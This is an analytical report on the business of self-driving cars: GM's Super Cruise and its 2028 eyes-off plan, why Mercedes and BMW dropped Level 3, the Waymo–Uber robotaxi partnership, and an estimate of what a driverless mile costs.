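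In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding its robotaxi service. It cited competition and the time and money needed to grow. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was franker in Fortune's *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026). She said that the company was "a generation behind on technology" and that GM doesn't run taxi or bus fleets. She also said she would probably buy Cruise again, because much of its technology and staff moved to GM's work on private cars.

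The better explanation is that GM was behind on technology, since it already had no taxi business when it bought Cruise. By late 2024 Waymo was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week, and it has since raised another $16 billion. GM would have needed to spend on a similar scale to catch up.

### Super Cruise

GM launched Super Cruise on a Cadillac in 2017. The system steers, brakes and accelerates on roads that GM has mapped in advance. The driver can take both hands off the wheel but must still supervise, and a camera monitors the driver's face. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives warnings. If the driver still doesn't respond, it slows to a stop and calls for help.

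GM says the map now covers about 600,000 miles of road. Chilton (2026) reported in *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* that drivers had driven more than 1.2 billion hands-free miles by October 2026. A year earlier, when the total was 700 million, GM (2025) said there had been no reported crashes "attributed to the system", although the driver is responsible throughout.

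GM's Super Cruise passed 500,000 subscribers in autumn 2025. In July 2026 GM said it was on track for more than 850,000 by the end of the year, according to 金融界's *通用汽车(GM.N)：有望在年底前实现超过85万名Super Cruise订阅用户* (2026). That would be about half the number of people who pay for Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

But these figures don't show how many drivers would choose to pay for Super Cruise. GM usually includes several years of it when it sells a car with the equipment, so many subscribers have not yet had to decide whether to renew. From 2027, Super Cruise will be standard on the expensive versions of GM's two big pickups, the Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra, and optional on most other versions. GM expects this to add 160,000 Super Cruise vehicles, according to its *Q2 2026 General Motors Co Earnings Call* (2026), but some buyers will have chosen the expensive versions for other features, such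 as leather seats.

Drivers also seem to use it less than the totals suggest. They drove roughly 500 million miles with it in the year to October 2026, when GM averaged perhaps 650,000 subscribers. That is about 770 miles each, or 12 hours a year at highway speed. An eyes-off version could be worth much more to them because they could do other things while the car drives, and they might switch it on more often.

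Super Cruise is still a small business. GM expected it to bring in more than $200 million in 2025, according to EVMagz, which is about 0.1% of GM's revenue. All of GM's software and services, including OnStar safety and connectivity subscriptions, should bring in over $3 billion in 2026. The bank UBS thinks GM's digital revenue could reach $9.6 billion by 2036, Claims Journal reports. That would equal about 5% of GM's current revenue, though with a much higher profit margin than its trucks.

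### Why Mercedes and BMW stopped

Carmakers have sold eyes-off driving before, mostly for use in traffic jams.

| System | First available | Top speed with eyes off | Where it worked | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 2021 | 50 km/h (31 mph) | Japanese expressways | Honda leased out 100 cars |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | 2022 | 60 km/h (37 mph); 95 km/h (59 mph) from 2025 | Motorways | From about €5,000 |
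| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | Late 2023 | 40 mph | Some freeways in California and Nevada | $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 2024 | 60 km/h (37 mph) | German motorways | €6,000 |

Drive Pilot let the driver watch a film or answer email while the car followed the traffic. In the United States it worked only in daylight and clear weather, on roads that Mercedes had approved, and with another car to follow. Above 40 mph the driver had to take over. The 2025 version in Germany worked at higher speeds but still needed a car ahead and stayed in the right-hand lane.

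A commuter in Los Angeles might spend 45 minutes on the freeway each way, ten of them in traffic slow enough for Drive Pilot. Over 250 working days, that is about 83 hours of use a year, so the $2,500 subscription costs about $30 an hour, or more after subtracting the hours lost to rain and dark evenings. If the system could handle the whole freeway journey, the same fee would cover 375 hours at less than $7 each.

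The cars were also expensive to build. Because the driver might be reading, the car had to drive safely until they took over, so Drive Pilot needed backup steering and braking, lidar, a sensor for wet roads and very precise positioning. Mercedes offered it on the S-Class and the electric EQS, which don't sell in large enough numbers to spread that cost.

Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, from the updated S-Class in January 2026, after low demand and high production costs, and BMW left its own Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade article from November 2026, describes both companies as giving up Level 3 for now, while driver assistance takes on more tasks and robotaxis advance. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had abandoned its Level 3 programme by October 2025, according to Automobile Magazine's *GM Promises Eyes-Off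 Autonomous Driving in 2028*.

Mercedes now focuses on supervised driving that works in many more places. MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, follows a route through city streets, including junctions and traffic lights. Mercedes priced it at $3,950 for three years in the United States. BMW's new electric iX3 lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), using software BMW developed with the chipmaker Qualcomm.

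The cheaper supervised systems do more of the driving, at higher speeds and on more roads, than the eyes-off systems did. Buyers seem to have preferred a car that drives most of the way while they watch the road to one that lets them read in a traffic jam. Mercedes is also skipping ahead to Level 4, preparing a driverless S-Class with Nvidia's driving software for use as a chauffeur-style taxi on platforms such as Uber. That car can be expensive because a fleet operator can earn money from it all day.

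### GM's plan for 2028

GM is entering eyes-off driving as the German companies leave it. In October 2025 it announced a system for the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV that costs about $130,000. The system will work on highways first, starting in 2028. Turquoise lights on the dashboard and door mirrors will show that the car is driving itself. The mirror lights are for other drivers, and some states don't currently allow them, according to Chilton.

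GM's car will combine lidar and radar with cameras, which the company presents as safer than Tesla's reliance on cameras alone. A single central computer will control the steering, brakes, propulsion and screens. A modern car can have 80 to more than 100 separate control units, which makes new features complicated to add (Feder, 2026, *GM Just Laid Out Its Entire Future*). GM is writing the new computer's software itself, although carmakers have traditionally left much of that work to suppliers.

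GM is also reusing Cruise's simulation tools and AI models trained on five million driverless miles. Those miles should help the software recognise objects and predict what other people will do. But Cruise's driverless cars drove mostly on city streets at low speeds, so they offer little direct evidence of how a car will behave at 70 mph.

GM widened the plan on October 21, 2026. After the Escalade IQ, it plans to "quickly" bring the system to its best-selling gas-powered full-size pickups and SUVs, its three-row crossovers and its next electric cars, but it gave no dates for these. GM has begun track testing, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026).

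The pickups matter most to GM's business. GM sold more than 42% of the full-size pickups in the United States in the first half of 2026, and these trucks are among its most profitable vehicles. A lidar unit and a backup brake add a much smaller percentage to the price of a $70,000 truck than to the price of a small hatchback. GM could also spread the cost of writing the software over hundreds of thousands of sales a year. Towing is a new problem, however, because a heavy trailer lengthens the braking distance and can hide the road behind from the sensors.

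GM's longer-term idea is for the car to run errands with nobody in it. That would be Level 4, and the car would have to handle ordinary streets and car parks.

### Handing back the wheel

The difficult part of Level 3 is handing control back to the driver. Mercedes's system prompted the driver to take over within ten seconds. If they didn't respond, the car braked to a stop with its hazard lights on, called for help and unlocked the doors so rescuers could get in.

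Ten seconds is enough time for the driver to take over when the car can predict the need, such as at the end of the mapped highway or the driver's exit. But at 70 mph a car travels more than 300 metres in that time, so if a truck has broken down 200 metres ahead, the software has to brake or steer round it alone. An eyes-off system on a fast road therefore needs nearly all the emergency abilities of a driverless car. The human driver is mostly there to take over in places and weather the system can't handle.

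GM says that if the driver doesn't take over at the end of the highway stretch, the car will find a safe place to stop. That would be better than stopping in a live lane at night, but it is hard to do well. Cruise's car was trying to pull over when it dragged the pedestrian. On a highway, the software has to cross lanes of fast traffic, find a wide enough shoulder, and check that nobody is standing on it.

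Chilton calls GM's system Level 3. If the car could always reach a safe stop without human help, it would be close to a Level 4 car on the highway, but GM hasn't promised that. Some industry executives told Reuters that passing control back and forth between car and driver raises difficult safety and liability questions and may not interest enough buyers.

### What GM has to do differently

GM's system has to work at higher speeds than those from Mercedes and BMW, in free-flowing traffic without a car in front, for the whole highway part of a trip. European rules have allowed eyes-off driving at up to 130 km/h since 2023, but Mercedes and BMW stopped offering it before their systems reached that speed.

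It also has to work on most of the roads where Super Cruise already does. Otherwise GM could repeat the German carmakers' mistake of charging more for a system that can be used less often. GM says availability will depend on state law, and a truck owner who regularly drives from Ohio to Tennessee won't pay much for a feature that switches off at a state line.

The third change is selling the feature on ordinary vehicles, which GM has now promised but not scheduled. The Escalade IQ won't test demand very well, because it sells slowly and people who spend $130,000 on a car may buy the option out of curiosity. If GM launches the feature in 2028 and the pickups don't get it within a year or two, that would suggest the cost or the software is not where GM wants it.

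GM's record gives some reason for doubt. Paul Waatti, an analyst at AutoPacific, told Feder that GM's problem has historically been execution. Barra told Fortune "I'm done making predictions" because she had once expected GM's self-driving cars to be on the road in 2019, but she repeated the 2028 date a moment later. However, GM delayed Super Cruise until it was confident the system was safe, and has kept expanding it since.

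GM may also not be the first to sell eyes-off driving. Tesla is aiming to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. Rivian has aimed for eyes-off driving before GM, and Ford has announced it for 2028 on a new line of cheaper electric vehicles. Tesla has usually missed its dates, but if it met this one, GM's highway feature would compete with a car that could also drive itself on local streets.

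### Building taxis for other companies

Some carmakers sell vehicles for robotaxi services but don't run the services themselves. Other companies supply the driving system, the riders or both.

| Carmaker | Robotaxi work | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | Ioniq 5s for Waymo and for Motional | Waymo; Motional |
| Volkswagen | A driverless version of the ID. Buzz van for fleet operators and platforms | Mobileye |
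| Toyota | Cars for Pony in China; minivans for May Mobility in the United States | Pony; May Mobility |
| Nissan | Leafs for a planned Uber service in Tokyo | Wayve |
| Mercedes | S-Class for chauffeured robotaxi services | Nvidia |
| Stellantis | Vans and cars for platforms, including a planned 5,000 for Uber | Nvidia |
| Rivian | Up to 50,000 cars for Uber | Itself |

Hyundai owns most of Motional and also sells cars to Waymo, Motional's much larger competitor. If Waymo outcompetes Motional, Hyundai loses money on Motional but sells more Ioniqs.

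Among automakers, Volkswagen has gone furthest in turning self-driving into a product. After Argo closed, it built Mobileye's driving system into the ID. Buzz van, which has 13 cameras, nine lidar units and five radar units. Its subsidiary MOIA sells the van with software that books rides and manages the fleet, so a city bus company could in principle buy a whole robotaxi service. Volkswagen has also agreed to supply vans to Uber, starting in Los Angeles.

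A supplier gets paid when it delivers the car, whether or not anyone rides in it, so it carries much less risk than Waymo or Uber. It also earns much less if the service succeeds, because it makes only a carmaker's margin on each vehicle, with no share of the fares. Its orders depend on the customer's forecasts. Jaguar built far fewer than the 20,000 cars it had planned to build for Waymo.

Rivian is trying to develop self-driving for both family cars and robotaxis. It is designing its own driving software and chip, and it sells the same software to owners as a supervised feature for $2,500 or $49.99 a month. The Uber order would let it spread the development cost over taxis as well as family cars. But Rivian is much smaller than GM, has no earlier robotaxi programme to draw on, and is taking on work that Ford and Volkswagen together stopped funding before it was finished.

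### Buying the driving system

Most carmakers buy at least part of the driving system from a supplier. Suppliers differ mainly in how much of it they provide.

Nvidia sells carmakers the computer and, if they want it, the driving software. GM buys Nvidia's processors and writes its own driving software, while Mercedes buys both from Nvidia. Toyota has chosen Nvidia's computer and operating system for some of its next cars. Nvidia also publishes a standard design for the whole set of sensors and computers, which carmakers can copy when building driverless cars.

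Mobileye usually sells a chip with its software already installed. The chip locates lanes, cars and pedestrians in the camera feeds. Carmakers have put Mobileye's chips in well over 100 million cars, mostly for basic features such as emergency braking. Mobileye also sells complete systems for supervised, eyes-off and driverless use, and Volkswagen's van uses the driverless system.

Wayve sells only software. It trains one large neural network on examples of driving, without a detailed map of each city, and adapts it to each carmaker's choice of sensors and processor. Nissan plans to use the software in its ProPilot driver assistance in Japan from the 2027 financial year, with the driver supervising. Nissan, Mercedes and Stellantis have all invested in Wayve.

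Buying a self-driving system costs far less than the $10 billion GM spent on Cruise, and it lets a mid-sized carmaker like Nissan keep up. But competitors can buy the same system. If Wayve's software makes Nissan's ProPilot the best system in Japan, another carmaker can sign with Wayve the next year. A carmaker that buys its system may also have to wait for the supplier to fix a fault or add a feature, which is why Anderson is developing GM's software in-house. "The world opens up when you control the software," he told Reuters.

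Waymo may also become a supplier to automakers. In April 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with Toyota to explore putting its technology in privately owned cars. If this led to a product, families could buy a Toyota with Waymo's system, and GM would be competing with technology that had already driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

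## Who controls the rider: the developer's own app or a ride-hailing platform

A robotaxi company has to find a new customer for every trip, 20 or more times a day for each car, while a carmaker that sells self-driving as a feature already has its customer. The robotaxi company can find riders through its own app, as Waymo does in most cities, or through a platform such as Uber, which already has them.

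Uber argues that it can keep the cars busier than a developer could on its own. A robotaxi costs about the same to own whether it makes 10 trips a day or 30, so a developer could earn more even after giving Uber part of each fare. Waymo increasingly argues that it can find riders itself. It would then keep the whole fare and decide who gets a car, how clean the car is and where it goes between trips.

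The two companies have worked together since 2023, and their partnership is the best test of these arguments so far.

### Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta

Waymo had been selling rides on its own app in Phoenix since 2020. In May 2023, five years after settling their lawsuit, Waymo and Uber signed a deal. Later that year some Uber customers in Phoenix began to get rides in Waymos, and Waymos also delivered food for Uber. The programme stayed small, reaching "just over a dozen vehicles", according to an Uber spokesperson quoted in Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026). Waymo's whole Phoenix fleet had grown to more than 500 cars by September 2026.

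The next deal gave Uber a much larger role. In September 2024 the companies announced that Waymo would come to Austin and Atlanta. Fortune (2024) reported that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, promised developers "high utilization" of their expensive fleets that week. Service began in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June. In both cities riders can book a Waymo only through Uber, which also looks after the cars. Austin had 100 Waymos when service began in Atlanta, according to RTTNews. By September 2026 Austin had more than 300 and Atlanta had more than 200.

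Waymo has not announced another city with Uber since. It opened Miami, Nashville and three more Texas cities on its own app.

Food deliveries under the Phoenix deal stopped in May 2025, and rides stopped a year later, when the agreement expired. Neither company announced the end of the rides. Customers noticed that the cars were gone from Uber, according to *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* (Popa, 2026). Waymo returned the cars to its own fleet, which also makes deliveries for DoorDash, Uber's rival in food delivery. Uber says another developer will replace Waymo in Phoenix but has not named it.

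### What changes in January 2028

On July 24, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Waymo had discussed leaving its remaining agreements with Uber. Uber confirmed a narrower change, saying Waymo had given notice that it will also offer rides in Austin and Atlanta through its own app from January 2028, the earliest the contract allows.

The exclusivity ends in January 2028, but Uber says Waymo's app will run "alongside" the existing service. Uber also says the current cars will stay on its platform until at least May 2028, when the contract expires, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Riders in the two cities should therefore have at least four months to book a Waymo on either app. Some outlets reported the change as the end of the partnership, including Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026) and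 Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

Neither Waymo nor Uber has said what will happen to their partnership after May 2028. *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Waymo has not ruled out a complete split.

The exclusivity binds Uber too. An Uber spokesperson said ending it would let the company bring other developers' cars to Austin and Atlanta. Investors still saw the notice as bad news, and Uber's shares fell by more than 4% that day.

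### What each side complains about

The Financial Times also reported Waymo's and Uber's complaints about each other's work, which Vimal summarises. Waymo is unhappy with how clean the cars are in Austin and Atlanta and with how Uber routes them. In May 2026 dozens of Waymos blocked an Atlanta cul-de-sac, and the newspaper's sources said Uber had sent them there.

Uber says Waymo has supplied too few cars. It also objects to the financial terms and to losing access to the cars in bad weather. In December 2025, Uber contacted Waymo after Waymo cars in Austin drove past stopped school buses.

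These accounts come from unnamed people, but they fit the way the companies divide the work. Waymo's software drives the car, while Uber matches it with riders and keeps it clean, so each company can lose customers through the other's mistakes. A rider who gets into a dirty car will probably blame Waymo, because Waymo's name is on the door, and a parent who sees one of the cars pass a school bus may decide not to trust Uber.

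Uber has complained about the weather, but it also uses bad weather as a selling point for its network. In February 2026 it told investors that it had taken driverless cars off the app during winter storms, at its partners' request, without customers noticing much. But Uber still loses cars it was counting on during storms, when many people want a ride.

Uber and Waymo have also argued in public. In April, according to the financial news site PWS, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, posted a video of a Waymo overtaking a bus in the wrong lane and trying to squeeze in front of his car. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, wrote that Uber could hardly be surprised if the partnership suffered. The two companies also lobby for different robotaxi laws.

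In November, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, explained why the company wants riders to use its own app. She said that Waymo had turned to partners early on because it lacked scale, but that booking through one was "a little bit of a crapshoot", since a rider might get a Waymo or a human driver. Riders who use Waymo's app in San Francisco want the same app when they travel. "It's important for us to have that relationship with the rider," Mawakana told Bloomberg, in remarks that Slashdot reprinted.

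Riders seem to like the Waymos they get on Uber. By June 2025, they were rating trips in Austin 4.9 stars on average. But they can't insist on getting a Waymo, and the same is true of Zoox in Las Vegas.

Not knowing whether a Waymo will come is annoying, but it helps Uber keep the cars busy. When a customer orders an ordinary ride, Uber can send the closest car, so an idle Waymo can pick up someone who didn't ask for one. If every rider who wanted a Waymo could insist on it, many would have to wait on a Saturday night. Uber has said it will eventually let customers choose a driverless car, and it expects the cars to get even more trips that way. That could be true in quiet hours, when there are Waymos to spare.

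### Does Uber keep the cars busier?

Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026) estimates that driverless cars on Uber in Austin and Atlanta made about 30% more trips a day than cars on developers' own apps in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles alone. Riders in Austin and Atlanta also waited about 25% less.

Uber attributes this to its human drivers, who cover peak demand. In Austin, demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and at the quietest times it falls to about 5% of the weekly peak.

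The comparison has some weaknesses. Uber knows how many trips its own cars make, but it had to estimate the other figures from California state filings, outside data and published reports. Much of the gap also comes from Los Angeles, where Uber puts trips per car at about half the San Francisco level. At more than twice the Los Angeles level, cars in Austin and Atlanta therefore did about as well as cars in San Francisco, or somewhat better. That is still a good result for Uber, because San Francisco is dense and rich and its trips are short.

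Fleet size also affects how busy the cars are, since almost any app could keep a small fleet busy in a big city. By September 2026 Los Angeles had more than seven Waymos per square mile and Austin had about two. Uber replies that trips per car held steady as Waymo added cars and the operating area grew.

Waymo's own cars have also become busier. In September 2026 they gave a record of about 357,000 rides a week in California, where Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. That is about 24 trips per car per day, all booked through Waymo's own app. Khosrowshahi's range for cars on Uber is not much higher, at the mid-20s to low 30s, so Uber's advantage is probably real but may now be smaller than 30%.

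According to Uber, the yearly growth rate of first-time riders in Austin and Atlanta rose by nine percentage points after Waymos arrived. Something else may have contributed, but if people joined Uber to try a Waymo, Waymo was also bringing customers to Uber, which helps Waymo's case.

### Can Waymo win riders itself?

San Francisco provides the strongest evidence that a developer's own app can win riders from ride-hailing platforms. *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (Donnelly, 2025) gives each company's share of trips that start and end inside Waymo's operating area. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* uses card spending, and its figures appear to cover the whole San Francisco market.

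| Measure | Date | Waymo | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips inside Waymo's area (Donnelly) | August 2023 | Just starting | 66% | 34% |
| Trips inside Waymo's area (Donnelly) | End of 2024 | About 22% | 55% | 22% |
| Card spending (Earnest Analytics) | End of 2023 | About 2% | 63% | 35% |
| Card spending (Earnest Analytics) | January 2025 | Over 14% | Under 55% | 31% |

Waymo's share at the start of 2025 was about 22% excluding trips it could not make at the time, such as those to the airport, and about 14% including them. The first figure shows how many people choose Waymo when it is an option, while the second is a better guide to how much business Uber and Lyft had lost.

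By June 2025, the research firm YipitData estimated Waymo's share of ride-hailing at 27%, ahead of Lyft, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). News reports often call this Waymo's share of San Francisco. But YipitData's published series, reproduced by the investment firm BOND, uses a panel of email receipts to estimate spending inside Waymo's operating area, so the 27% is probably also a share of that smaller market.

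Waymo won those customers while charging more than its rivals. In early 2026, The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reported on a price survey that found Waymo cost about 13% more than Uber on average, down from 30% to 40% more in mid-2025. But Uber estimated that driverless rides in Los Angeles cost about 20% less than an equivalent UberX. Waymo may be able to charge a premium in San Francisco and still need discounts elsewhere.

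Few of Waymo's customers seem to have dropped Uber so far. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix who started using Waymo's app in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, about as much as the 13.2% fall among similar customers who never used Waymo. The Waymo users' total rides rose by 11%, so they seem to have added Waymo trips to their Uber trips. But the sample is small, and these people were unusually heavy Uber users before they tried Waymo, so later customers may behave differently.

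Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) report that the company's share in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix was higher than a year earlier, even inside the areas where robotaxis operate. Uber gave no percentages, and the claim is hard to reconcile with its rivals' figures. Waymo's California rides grew by about half in the year to September, and Lyft says its rides in the robotaxi part of San Francisco grew by about 20%. If both rates apply to the same area, Uber's trips there would need to have grown by more than a third for its share to rise. That is possible, since Uber cut prices in California, but the periods don't match exactly and Uber hasn't published the growth rate needed to check.

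### What Nashville can show

Nashville is the only city where riders can now book the same Waymo cars on two apps, Waymo's and Lyft's. Waymo plans to start offering its cars in Austin and Atlanta on both its own app and Uber's. Phoenix also had two apps, but a dozen cars were too few to learn much from.

Nashville is a better test of what a platform adds than a comparison of Austin with Los Angeles, because the cars, streets and weather are the same for both apps. If trips per car rose after Lyft joined in September, and waits for Waymo's own customers didn't get much longer, that would suggest a platform brings in riders the developer couldn't find alone. The number of Lyft customers who later download Waymo's app also matters, since those riders may not need Lyft next time.

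Neither company has published these figures. When they do, Waymo's airport service, which began in October, will complicate the comparison because it would probably have added trips even without Lyft. Lyft is also much smaller than Uber, so a small gain from Lyft in Nashville wouldn't prove that Uber adds little.

It also matters who gets the car when customers on both apps want it. If Waymo served its own customers first on Saturday night and gave Lyft the spare cars on Monday morning, Lyft would get extra cars when it needed them least. Waymo would keep the full fare at the busiest times and share it only when the car might otherwise be empty.

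### Who needs whom

A made-up example shows how the two sides might bargain. Suppose a Waymo car makes 20 trips a day on Waymo's own app at $20 each, and 26 trips on Uber at the same fare. The car brings in $400 a day on Waymo's app and $520 on Uber. Waymo would refuse any deal that leaves it with less than $400, so Uber can keep at most $120, or 23% of the fares. In practice Uber would have to accept less, because the extra trips also use electricity and wear out the car.

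A new developer is in a weaker position. If few people have its app, each car might make four trips a day without Uber and bring in $80. Almost any share of $520 would be better, so Uber could ask for much more than 23%, as long as the developer could still pay for its cars. The developer's best protection would be a competing offer from Lyft.

The number of good developers matters as much as the quality of each one's app. If a city has only one, platforms have to compete for its cars. After Waymo's notice to Uber, an analyst told Smart Cities Dive that there might be "a new marriage between Waymo and Lyft". With five good developers, Uber could turn down an expensive one and use the others' cars instead. Khosrowshahi said on Uber's August earnings call that the company had time to build up other partners and create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning better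 terms for Uber.

Uber expects developers' own apps to coexist with ride-hailing platforms, as airline and hotel apps do with online travel agents. That comparison doesn't settle which side will do better, because travel agents usually earn a much larger commission from hotels, of which there are many, than from airlines, of which there are few. Robotaxi developers currently look more like airlines. Waymo and Tesla run the two largest American fleets, and both have their own apps. Tesla's Elon Musk had already told Uber he wanted to roll out robotaxis alone, according to *Uber CEO says Musk wants to go alone on Tesla Robotaxi rollout* (Lung and Cranny, 2025).

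Uber has until at least May 2028 to change that in Austin and Atlanta, where it would need more than 500 driverless cars to replace Waymo's current fleet. That is probably more than twice as many as all its other partners combined will have on the app at the end of 2026.

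## What a driverless mile costs and who earns from it

Waymo and Uber can only divide what is left of a fare after somebody has paid for the car, the electricity, the insurance and the staff. American companies don't publish what that comes to for one car, but a simple formula and some partial figures give a rough answer:

> Cost per paid mile = (vehicle + depot + energy + insurance + staff, each per mile driven) ÷ share of miles that carry a paying rider

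The vehicle term is the price of the car, including its sensors and computers, divided by the miles it drives in its lifetime. The depot term covers cleaning, repairs and parking. The staff term covers the people who watch the cars or help them remotely. The division at the end accounts for the many miles a robotaxi drives empty, on its way to the next rider or to a charger, which fares also have to cover.

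### A person costs more than the sensors

If a car lasts 300,000 miles and riders pay for 60% of them, its purchase price is spread over 180,000 paid miles. That comes to 56 cents per paid mile for a $100,000 car and 17 cents for a $30,000 car, a difference of 39 cents.

An employee who rides in the car for $30 an hour costs $2.50 per paid mile if the car drives 12 paid miles an hour. If the employee instead works in an office and looks after ten cars at once, the cost falls to 25 cents. That saves $2.25 a mile, nearly six times as much as switching to the cheaper car.

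Counting only the car and the staff, the $100,000 car with remote help costs 81 cents per paid mile, and the $30,000 car with a safety monitor costs $2.67. Tesla still pays for monitors in its Bay Area service. In Texas and Florida, where it has mostly removed them, its cheaper car starts to matter, because 39 cents per paid mile is a big difference between two companies that both operate without monitors.

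### What each term costs in 2026

Tesla sells the Cybercab for $29,990 and puts the cost of building it below $30,000, according to 定焦One's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026). Baidu told investors early in 2026 that its RT6 robotaxi also costs less than $30,000. Uber expects to pay $70,000 to $80,000 for each Lucid. Waymo doesn't publish a figure, but Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, which is investor research, gives its target as under $50,000, which suggests that its cars cost more now.

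The 300,000-mile lifetime is also an assumption. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,340 miles a week in November 2026, and at that rate they would reach it in just over four years. The Chinese developer Pony.ai spreads the cost of its cars over six years, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If a car wore out at 200,000 miles instead, the vehicle cost per mile would rise by half.

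The best figure for depot costs is an estimate by JPMorgan and Dolphin Research, reported in 虎嗅's *无方向盘的特斯拉 Cybercab，开进真实世界* (2026), that cleaning and depot work for a Cybercab comes to 15 cents a mile. Flexdrive's hiring in Nashville suggests that this may be low. Seventy full-time workers at $30 an hour would cost $84,000 a week. If they served 300 cars, each driving Waymo's average distance, the fleet would cover about 400,000 miles a week, and wages alone would come to 21 cents a mile. Spreading the same wages over a bigger fleet would lower that figure.

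Tesla designed the Cybercab to need less of this work. It charges wirelessly when it parks in the right spot, so nobody has to plug it in. If a rider leaves a door open, staff can close it remotely. With an ordinary car, someone might have to drive out to close it.

Energy is the smallest cost. The Cybercab uses 165 watt-hours a mile, and *Tesla Cybercab Is Super Efficient* (Shahan, 2026) puts the cost of that electricity at about 2.6 cents. A heavier car might use twice as much electricity.

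Insurance could cost more than the car. The same analysts estimate 20 to 35 cents a mile for insuring the Cybercab. Pony.ai reports actual premiums in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (小马智行, 2026). The premium on its newest cars fell by 19% at renewal, from about 50% of a human-driven taxi's premium in 2025 to about 40%. If the American analysts started from taxi rates, a similar 60% discount would cut 25 cents a mile to 10.

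Waymo's February figures allow an estimate of what remote staff cost. At $30 an hour, its roughly 70 agents would cost about 9 cents for each of the four million miles its cars drove in a week, or 15 cents per paid mile. Waymo probably pays less, because about half of the agents work in the Philippines.

The cost is closer to 15 cents than to the 6 cents one might expect with 43 cars to an agent, because Waymo pays agents around the clock, including the hours when many cars are parked or charging.

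Pony.ai told investors it was on track for one remote assistant per 30 cars. But AutocarMax's *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业* (2026) states that Chinese policy requires at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different jobs. American developers mostly don't disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't judge how much further the cost of remote staff could fall.

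The last number is the share of miles with a rider on board. In California, Waymo's was about 59% in the second quarter of 2026 and 52% in the third. Adding cars to an area usually raises this share because the next rider is then closer. Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, told investors that expanding into new areas without adding cars would make the fleet less dense.

### Waymo, the Cybercab and a customer's car

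The table applies the formula to three cars. It assumes prices of $100,000 for a Waymo-style car, $30,000 for a Cybercab and $40,000 for a customer's Tesla. It also assumes that each car lasts 300,000 miles, costs 25 cents a mile to insure and has Waymo's level of remote staffing.

| Cost per mile driven | Waymo-style car | Cybercab | Customer's Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 33¢ | 10¢ | 13¢ |
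| Depot and cleaning | 15¢ | 15¢ | 15¢ |
| Energy | 5¢ | 3¢ | 4¢ |
| Insurance | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Remote staff | 9¢ | 9¢ | 9¢ |
| Total | 87¢ | 62¢ | 66¢ |
| Per paid mile, if 60% of miles are paid | $1.45 | $1.03 | $1.10 |

虎嗅 gives outside estimates of $1.43 a mile for Waymo and $1.71 for ordinary ride-hailing. The Waymo figure is very close to the one in the table, but partly by luck, because the car's price and the insurance are both guesses. With a $50,000 car, Waymo's cost would fall to $1.18 a mile. With only 52% of miles paid, it would rise to $1.67, so a quarter with many empty miles could offset most of the savings from halving the car's price.

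If Waymo borrowed $100,000 at 9% interest to buy a car and gradually repaid the loan over the car's life, the interest would add roughly 11 cents per paid mile.

Musk's long-term target for the Cybercab is 20 cents a mile, including electricity, depreciation, insurance and maintenance. Depreciation and electricity account for about 13 cents, leaving 7 for everything else, and the analysts expect insurance to cost three to five times that remainder. They estimate the full cost at 49 to 90 cents a mile. Tesla could get closer to its target if the car lasted 600,000 miles and had very few crashes, but the fleet hasn't driven enough yet to show whether it will do either.

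The Cybercab is still cheap to run. Its fares in Austin were about $1.50 to $2 a mile for trips of three to eight miles, according to figures that 定焦One credits to the broker China Renaissance. That leaves a decent margin over a cost of $1.03 a mile. If only 35% of the miles were paid, the cost would be $1.77 and most of the margin would be gone. The paid share could easily fall that low in a city where Tesla has a few dozen cars spread over hundreds of square miles.

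### What riders pay and how long they wait

The best fare comparison comes from Obi (2026), a service that compares ride prices, which simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* compares the resulting averages with Obi's from April 2025, and Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap* reports the wait times.

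| Service | Average fare, April 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Average wait, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
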